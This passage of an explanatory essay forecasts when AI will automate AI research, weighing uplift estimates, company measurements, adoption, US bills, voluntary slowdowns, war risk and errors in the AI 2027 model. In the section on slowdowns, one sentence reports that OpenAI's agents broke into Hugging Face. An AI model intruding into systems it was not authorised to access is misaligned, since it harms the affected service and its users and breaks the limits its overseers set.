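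The uplift barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers must have become 23 times as fast at coding to produce so much code, and now spend only 17% of their time on it. They put the hours they saved into everything else, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they became only about four times as fast and now spend 95% of their time coding, which gives an uplift of 3.1x.

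A bigger problem is that AI writes longer code. In the 2025 trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. Correcting for the extra length, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the uplift to around 2x. Some of the remaining code may also be barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, well below what Anthropic's staff report and well above what METR's experiment on open-source developers found.

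### Measurements of whole companies

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second measure is closer to what a forecaster needs to know, because AI was already writing most of the code in May, but people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work three months later.

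OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work, as the table shows. The figures for technical questions and for environments come from an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

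| Work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do best at reading something and reporting on it, and much worse at building something that other people's work will depend on. In the earlier illustration, a 25% success rate saved no time, so this kind of building may hardly have sped up.

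If the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October, agents will complete 90% of tasks in both length groups around the beginning of 2028. This is only a rough guide. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, the success rate will rise even without better AI. If they delegate harder work instead, the rate will understate the improvement.

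The same data allow a rough estimate of how far AI performance on real work lags behind performance on tests. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours on the company's own work. The best systems in METR's November tests had horizons of about a working week. The gap is nearly four doublings, or a little over a year at 3.6 months per doubling. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person. Some forecasting models, including Lifland's, also already include part of this gap because they adjust for real work being messier than tests.

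People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers on the first stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with everything.

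Google DeepMind is the most cautious of the three companies. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on its new model, finds that AI research has not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that AI has automated some components of the work but humans remain involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. It adds that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but a person checked every change before release. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, while about 88% still needed human editing.

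### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. METR's trial tested tools from early 2025, and OpenAI's latest figures are from October 2026. When success rates double in seven months, a result more than a year old is weak evidence about the present. The trial is still useful because it showed that experienced people misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

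The larger reason is that the figures describe different things. A task can go faster without the researcher getting more done, and researchers can get more done without the company's AI improving equally faster. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, although its staff were reporting 4x. Kwa reconciles such figures with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that

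research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, Kwa's estimated researcher uplift of 2.8x makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5x. The staff's own estimate of 4x would make research 2.1 times as fast, somewhat more than is consistent with Anthropic's statement, so they probably did exaggerate. The formula also fits the autumn evidence. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7x acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which would require an uplift of about 2.6x, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x for the second quarter.

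OpenAI's staff valued their agents at less than this in a survey of 101 people. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, the uplift is about 1.7x, and research runs about 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The answer about computing power implies a research speedup of less than 1.2x. These are guesses about an imaginary trade, but respondents had to weigh AI against something they know the value of.

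The best comparison between companies is how fast their models improve. OpenAI's internal capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar. That is 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's index for the whole field, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two indices combine different benchmarks. DeepMind's 92-test index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 1.3-fold increase is not statistically significant. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic.

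DeepMind's finding of "no significant speed-up" is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than it sounds, because six months of data could not distinguish a 30% speed-up from noise. There may also have been no speed-up at all, and DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and computing power. Anthropic's faster improvement may reflect a real difference between the companies. By August, Anthropic's agents did a quarter of the research work with little supervision, while DeepMind's staff were fully delegating about an eighth of code changes.

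Google's leaders have made stronger claims than DeepMind's report supports. Around the time the report appeared, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to build their successors. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not explain how Google does this, and he also credited investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* points out.

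AI could have begun to matter more between September, when DeepMind's data end, and late November. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about four models, only one of which was Argon. But an interview about why a company has caught up with its rivals is weaker evidence than measurements, so the October finding deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes new ones.

Counts of activity are the least informative of these figures. In October, a typical OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, but nothing else that OpenAI measured grew elevenfold. The most useful single number for a forecaster is the speed at which models improve. Surveys and task success are mainly useful for judging how much of that speed is due to AI.

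### Adoption in the wider economy

Hospitals, banks and factories will take much longer than AI companies to reorganise their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around electric power.

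Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness. A hospital can discover such a flaw only through slow, careful trials, and a better model doesn't remove the need for them.

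Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing use with reliance. In a survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Anthropic's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale, where AI accounts for over 80% of code but only 26% of research work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human jobs to consist increasingly of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, which roughly describes what many researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind now do. If AI companies keep people in those roles, a milestone that requires research without people could arrive long after AI is able to do the work.

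The main argument against a long adoption delay is that AI companies adopt AI far faster than anyone else. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage to whoever automates it first. AI companies also know their own work better than any outside supplier could, and they need no procurement process to use their own models. Factories took decades to electrify, but Anthropic went from AI writing a few percent of its code to over 80% in 16 months, and the lightly supervised share of its research rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

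Slow adoption elsewhere does not imply slow research either, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat progress in methods as a separate process. Their evidence from hospitals is useful for forecasting when AI will diagnose patients unaided, but it is a poor guide to when an AI company will stop needing programmers. Evidence from inside the companies suggests a lag of around a year between AI doing well on tests and doing the actual work, and the lag would be longer if approvals and security rules tightened.

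Adoption in the wider economy affects AI research mainly through funding. AI companies and their backers pay for chips partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect customers to spend more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Xataka reports that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day this autumn because investors feared the plan would not pay off. If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, some of those fears will prove justified.

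So far customers have bought AI quickly enough to keep the spending going. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Customers can pay for AI before reorganising their whole company, and many probably start with the tasks that need the least change. Revenue can therefore grow fast for some time even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, but in that case growth would have to slow once the easy uses ran out.

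Such a slowdown would take time to reach AI research, because companies have already ordered most of the computing power due in 2027. At first, weak sales would leave them with spare chips they could use for experiments. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy therefore matters most to forecasters who already expect automating AI research to take until the 2030s.

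## Regulation, deliberate slowdowns and shocks

Scarce chips, slow experiments and cautious managers all hold back AI research to some degree, and forecasters have to estimate how much. But a law, an agreed pause or a war may never happen. A forecaster can either state the assumption that no such event occurs, which gives a conditional forecast, or estimate how likely such an event is and adjust the date accordingly.

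### Which question the forecast answers

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic began by assuming no wars or slowdowns, but they described their all-things-considered forecast as allowing for geopolitics and macroeconomics. Lifland's median was 2027 or 2028 in the two models and 2030 all things considered. Readers cannot tell whether any of the extra time accounts for possible wars or laws.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project found that its forecasters had been answering different questions. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters had hardly considered such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August, all of their forecasts have assumed that work goes as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative to readers than guesses about how likely various degrees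 of slowdown are.

There is a good case for their choice. Two people who agree about the technology but disagree about what Congress will do would publish different unconditional dates, and readers would mistake this for a disagreement about AI. The condition also helps anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. Suppose forecasters expect an Automated Coder (AC) in 2028 if nobody intervenes, but publish 2031 because they expect Congress to intervene. A senator who reads "2031" may conclude there is no hurry, and Congress may then never pass the law the forecast relied on.

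But most people who use forecasts have no say in whether AI development slows down. A university planning how many programmers to train needs a forecast of the actual date. A forecast that assumes no laws or wars will slow development is too early for that purpose, and the university cannot tell by how much. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If Congress slows the work in 2028 and no AC exists in 2030, nobody can say whether a forecast of 2029 was right. And the assumption of no slowdown is rarely exactly true. When OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments in August, it was already going a little slower than it technically could.

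### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the conditional forecast together with two more numbers, the probability *q* of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone if one happens. The unconditional forecast is then a weighted average:

P(milestone by t) = (1 − q) × P(milestone by t | no slowdown) + q × P(milestone by t | slowdown)

Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 30% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. Each 10-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the overall chance by 3 points, so it falls below 50% only if the chance of a slowdown is more than one third.

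The table repeats the calculation for other years to show how the dates change. The values in its two conditional columns are invented for illustration, except those in the 2030 row.

| Milestone reached by the end of | If nothing intervenes | Under a slowdown | Overall, with a 25% chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| 2028 | 40% | 25% | 36% |
| 2029 | 52% | 28% | 46% |
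| 2030 | 60% | 30% | 52.5% |
| 2032 | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| 2035 | 84% | 56% | 77% |

The median moves by about nine months, from autumn 2029 to summer 2030. The date by which the milestone is 75% likely moves by almost two years, from 2033 to 2035. The probabilities for the early years hardly change, because a slowdown that has not begun or has only just begun cannot delay the milestone much.

The figures in the slowdown column depend on the kind of slowdown the forecaster assumes. A six-month pause in training delays later milestones by six months at most, and probably by less, because chip deliveries and research continue during the pause. A rule that halves the pace of progress doubles the remaining wait, so it adds two years to a milestone that was two years away when the rule took effect. A ban delays the milestone until the ban is repealed or someone breaks it.

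### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on the most advanced AI systems were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The three bills would affect a forecast very differently, because an AI company can reach the AC milestone without releasing anything.

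Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company could still use the model to write its own code while it waited. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that its original version, from July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A summary of that version from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists a duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A suspension would slow a company far more than the fine, which for a single violation would be at most $365 million over a year, less than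 1% of the $50 billion that Anthropic planned in 2025 to invest in infrastructure.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would act more directly than any other proposal on the milestones that forecasters care about. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, limit how fast a company's capabilities or inputs grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

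Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it did. The delayed measures would start in July 2028 if President Trump signed the bill in January 2027, in mid-2029 if Congress took until the end of 2027, and in mid-2030 at the earliest if the bill had to wait for the next president. The AI Futures Project calculated in August that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so most of the act would come too late to delay it. If an AC instead arrived in 2032, the measures would already have been in force for years.

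The earliest of these start dates is also the least likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports, and lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final bill. Even bipartisan AI bills move slowly. None of the bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

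Several US states already have AI laws, which Tam describes in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Companies can meet these requirements with more paperwork and more compliance staff, so the laws should hardly change a forecast.

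The White House can act faster than Congress. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October, led by the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe approval before release as the administration's current approach in practice. A government slowdown before mid-2028 is more likely to come from an executive order after an accident than from a new regulatory system.

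### Voluntary restraint

Companies could also slow down by choice. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. According to WLRN, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. Trump dismissed the calls two days later and said the idea that AI will destroy the world is a hoax.

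By later in the year, these calls had produced little that would delay a milestone. Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September, but AP describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits. METR found that Anthropic was improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but most of the period it examined came before the essay, so the finding does not show whether the company ignored its chief executive.

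Executives who sincerely want a slower pace may still not slow down, because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to competitors and cannot easily check whether they have stopped too. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend preparing tools to verify agreements before anyone needs them. An agreement among a few companies would be easier to reach than a treaty, but it would have to cover the companies' internal research, which is the hardest part for outsiders to observe.

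The effect of holding a model back on a forecast depends on whether the company also restricts its own use of the model. A company that only keeps a model from its customers can still use it for research, and it frees the chips that would have served those customers. The lost revenue could slow its growth later, but the AC may arrive no later and perhaps slightly sooner. If the company restricts its own use, its research slows. OpenAI's restrictions in August were of this kind, although its teams moved most of the affected computing power to other models.

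### Why slowdowns become likelier near the milestone

Politicians and executives react to what AI systems can do, so the chance of a slowdown should rise as the systems approach the milestone. The events of 2026 fit this. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and within weeks members of both parties had proposed bills to control or shut down AI systems. By September, 64% of Americans in a poll cited by AP thought AI was developing too fast.

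Most of this reaction has been talk, and some of it would have happened anyway in an election year. It has led to audits and draft bills, but so far to no federal limit on the pace of research. The reaction is some evidence that governments will respond to the next serious incident, but weaker evidence that they will respond in time.

If capability brings slowdowns on, the weighted average needs more care. Imagine two kinds of future. In 60% of them, AI reaches the milestone by 2030 if nothing intervenes, and in the other 40% it does not. A slowdown, if it comes, prevents half of the arrivals by 2030. When a slowdown is 25% likely in both kinds of future, the overall chance is 52.5%, as before. Now suppose a slowdown is 35% likely where progress is fast and only 10% likely where it is slow. The average is still 25%, but the overall chance falls to

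60% × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5) = 49.5%

because slowdowns now fall mainly on the futures in which there is something to delay. If they happened only where progress was fast, the figure would be 47.5%. The correction is 3 to 5 points, smaller than most forecasters' uncertainty about *q* itself.

The example also shows that "if there is no slowdown" can mean two things. If nobody were able to slow AI down, the milestone would arrive by 2030 in 60% of these futures. Among the futures in which no slowdown happens to occur, it arrives by then in only 52%, because many of the fast futures do have a slowdown and so are excluded. The AI Futures Project forecasts the first probability, but the weighted average strictly needs the second, unless the forecaster works through each kind of future separately, as above.

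### Rivalry between countries

Rivalry is the main reason a slowdown might not happen, and it could even speed up AI development. AP reports that Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition. A government that feared losing a race could pay for chips and power plants that private investors would not fund, or waive the permits that delay them. Progress might then be faster than even a forecast that assumes the fastest technically feasible pace, because the forecaster's estimate of that pace depends on how much funding they assumed.

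A third term in the weighted average can represent such a race. Suppose a slowdown remains 25% likely, a government-backed race is 10% likely, and the race would raise the chance of the milestone by 2030 from 60% to 70%. The overall chance then rises from 52.5% to 53.5%. The effect is small in this example because companies are already moving fast without the race.

China has not yet joined the kind of race *AI 2027* described. In August the AI Futures Project's forecasters judged that the Chinese government had probably not merged the country's AI projects or made a major effort to acquire computing power. *AI 2027* had placed both in mid-2026. The forecasters estimated that China had roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power. By one index, Chinese systems were about four months behind, though that may understate the gap.

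A unilateral American pause could delay the milestone by more than the four months of the US lead over China. Chinese companies would overtake American ones after four months if they kept their current pace, but they might slow down because they have far fewer chips and could learn less from rivals who had stopped releasing better systems. A pause of several years would probably just change who reached the milestone.

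Export controls affect this calculation. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to tighten them in the year-end defence bill. Tighter controls would slow Chinese companies without delaying a milestone that an American company reaches first. They might even make an American slowdown more likely, because a longer lead over China would give Washington more room to slow down.

Britain has less influence over the date. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could bind one of the leading developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on in the United States. British policy would matter more to a forecast if it helped bring about an agreement that both the United States and China joined.

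Rivalry can also lead to sabotage. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might take or threaten pre-emptive action. An attack on data centres would delay the milestone, but fear of an attack might make a government hide its research and speed it up. Like regulation, these outcomes become more likely as the milestone approaches.

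### War over Taiwan and other disasters

A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would damage the chip supply more than any law now under discussion. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so deliveries would stop within about four months, even for chips already ordered. Replacing the lost factories would take years.

Chips already in data centres would keep running, so research would continue, and the delay to a milestone would depend on how much work remained. If progress fell to a quarter of its former pace, a milestone one year away would arrive three years late, and a milestone two months away would arrive six months late. A forecaster who thinks AI labour now drives much of the progress should expect a smaller drop in pace.

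*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) offers a starting point for estimating the probability of such a war. It puts the chance of a severe war by 2043 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past that year at 75%. The 40% figure draws on forecasts about Taiwan from 2021 to 2023, so it is dated. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 40% risk comes to about 2.5% a year, or 5% by the end of 2028 and 10% by the end of 2030. If a war cut the chance of the milestone by 2030 from 60% to 30%, a 10% risk of war would lower the overall forecast by 3 percentage points.

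That adjustment is modest for such a terrible event because there is so little time for it to happen. The risk of a war unrelated to AI grows with the number of years before the milestone, while the risk of regulation grows with capability, however quickly it comes. A forecaster who moves the milestone from 2035 to 2029 should therefore cut the allowance for war by more than half, but may have to leave the one for regulation unchanged.

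Pandemics and depressions are less likely to delay AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that a pandemic would push AGI past 2043 and a 5% chance that a depression would. AI research doesn't need many people in one place, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A depression would slow research mainly by reducing investment, and only after companies had installed the chips they had already paid for.

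### Multiplying the chances of survival

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered other obstacles as well as wars and disasters. They listed ten conditions that would all have to be met for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is much harder to achieve than automating programming, so their estimate is of little use for forecasting the AC, but forecasters can use the same method for any milestone.

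| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
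| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The low estimate comes mostly from the first five factors, which concern technology and multiply to 1.1%. Including the 38% chance that none of the five derailments happens reduces the estimate to 0.4%.

Multiplying probabilities magnifies small differences in judgment. Ten factors of 80% each give a product of 11%, ten of 90% give 35%, and ten of 95% give 60%. Few people can reliably tell a 90% chance from a 95% one, yet that difference nearly doubles the result. A longer list also tends to give a lower answer, because every added factor is at most 100%.

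A critic in the discussion that followed objected that most of the items are difficulties that add up, not separate hurdles, so a better result on one can make up for a worse result on another. If algorithms turn out better than expected, for instance, AGI needs fewer chips. The critic compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1 in 32, because each quantity has an even chance of being above average. If the quantities are symmetric, the right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value can offset a low one.

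The critic also found the list one-sided. The 70% for war in effect corrects for something that lengthens timelines, but no entry corrects for anything that shortens them, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. Such an entry would have to multiply the result by more than one, which is impossible in a list of survival probabilities because no probability can exceed one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated some of this. In their paper, they ask whether the framework is a trick, and show that it does not always give tiny answers by pointing to a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. In reply to the critic, they stressed that each probability assumes the earlier events have already happened. Some of the events would be much less likely on their own, but progress towards AGI would speed them up. They also explained that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond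 2043, not the chance of peace, and that they expect most wars not to cause such a delay.

Their point about conditional probabilities is correct as mathematics. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and this holds however strongly the events are correlated. The difficulty is in supplying the right numbers. If the same crisis would bring war, depression and heavy regulation together, a future that has escaped one has probably escaped the others, and the later probabilities should be close to 100%. If all five derailments always came together, the chance of avoiding them would be 70%, the lowest single figure, instead of 38%. People who fill in such a list one line at a time easily forget to raise the later figures.

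Using conditional probabilities does not resolve the critic's other objection, which would apply even if the five random quantities in the comparison were entirely independent. The product gives the chance that all ten things happen, which equals the chance of the milestone only if the milestone requires all ten. This requirement holds by definition for avoiding derailments, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count an event as a derailment only if it delays AGI past 2043, but it is doubtful for chip production. The two sides eventually agreed that their largest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. The evidence from Anthropic in 2026 supports the critic on this point, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected AI to accelerate its own development to some extent.

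Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think AGI is near to lower the odds of derailment. The paper's 38% chance of avoiding derailment for 20 years corresponds to a risk of about 5% a year, or 18% over the four years to the end of 2030. This estimate is rough, since the risk of regulation is not constant and a short delay is enough to miss a nearby date. A forecaster who starts from a 60% chance by 2030 and multiplies by 38% gets 23%. With the four-year risk, the result is 49%, or 55% if the milestone still has a 30% chance of arriving on time after a derailment.

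## Errors in the model itself, and the adjustments forecasters have published

A forecaster who has allowed for chip shortages, slow adoption, laws and wars still assumes that the capability model is otherwise right. The model's range of dates does not include the possibility that this assumption is wrong. A Monte Carlo simulation draws new inputs for every run but always uses the same equations and code, so a mistake in either shifts all the runs together and does not show up in their spread.

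### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to allow for such mistakes when scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the scientists' argument is sound. The scientists' calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

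P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

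AI timeline models give less extreme probabilities, but they are much more likely to be flawed. For example, a model might give a 60% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) by the end of 2030 and a 2% chance that it takes until after 2060. A forecaster thinks the model is 30% likely to be seriously wrong, and in that case would give 40% and 15% instead. Allowing for this possibility lowers the first probability from 60% to 54% and roughly triples the second, from 2% to about 6%. As Ord and colleagues point out, the correction matters most where the model's probability is close to zero or one.

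They divide the possible flaws into three groups. A calculation error is a slip in the arithmetic or the code, like the mix-up of imperial and metric units that led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. A model error leaves out something that matters. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. A theory error is a flaw in the background knowledge. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The argument is sound only if it avoids all three errors, so if a forecaster is 90% confident that it avoids each one, the chance that it is sound is about 73%.

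Thompson and Smith (2019) point out in *Escape from model-land* that the equations are exactly right inside a simulation, and the share of runs with a given outcome is that outcome's probability, but neither is true in the real world. A simulation also cannot produce events that depend on something left out of it. Many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, so a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 could not occur in them.

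Thompson and Smith describe two ways to judge how far to trust a model. When new outcomes arrive often, as with daily weather, forecasters can keep testing the model's predictions. When the outcome is decades away or happens only once, experts have to judge the model's limits and estimate how likely it is to fail. Climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013, when they judged that the true global temperature in 2100 had only about a two in three chance of falling inside their models' 90% range. The same proportional cut would give an AI forecast's 80% interval a 59% chance of containing the true date.

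An AC will arrive only once, so forecasters can't test a model's predicted AC date repeatedly. But they can check the same model's time horizon predictions each quarter.

### What went wrong in the *AI 2027* model

The model that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 contained a plain calculation error. It assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress slightly faster, say 1.1 times, and that a superhuman coder (SC) would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the period in between, the authors meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI, which is the multiplier minus one. Halfway to an SC, the multiplier should have been

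0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) + 1 = 1.87

Their code left out the subtraction and interpolated the multiplier itself:

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

In the model, AI therefore sped up research far too much in the years before an SC, which made the median SC date about nine months too early.

In May 2025 Lifland corrected several other problems after feedback from a reader. The table shows how far each change moved the median of the two methods. The effects are accurate only to within a month or two, so they do not add up exactly.

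| Change | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Doublings more likely to start shortening at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| That share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
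| New projections of staff and computing power | no change | 6 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| **All changes** | **18 months later** | **15 months later** |

The AI Futures Project's rebuild in December 2025 also moved the median for full coding automation, by three to five years compared with the April model. The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. In the comparison that gave a five-year difference, slower-than-expected growth in measured time horizons explained only about 0.6 years. The rebuild also corrected the coding error and the treatment of diminishing returns, so the three revisions overlap and their effects cannot be added together.

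The April model's time-horizon-extension method gave a 50% chance of an SC by its median date. The rebuilt model gave a 9% chance by the same date. Most of that difference came from decisions about how to represent AI's contribution to research, and the April simulation never varied those decisions.

### How much of the forecast is judgement

A pseudonymous computational physicist wrote the most detailed criticism of the 2025 model. The physicist's main complaint was that the forecast looked like an extrapolation from data but rested mostly on the forecasters' guesses.

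One example was RE-Bench, the starting point of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a date in 2026 for AI to match the best humans, but they had to assume where the curve would level off. When the physicist estimated that level from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost at once, below human level. The simulation drew from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, rather than using the fitted date, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

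The physicist was equally critical of the curve with shortening doublings, because it reaches infinity at a fixed date wherever it starts. Someone who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still got a median of 2035. The data did not justify the curve either. The physicist fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A forecaster can get almost any date from a model with nine or more adjustable numbers.

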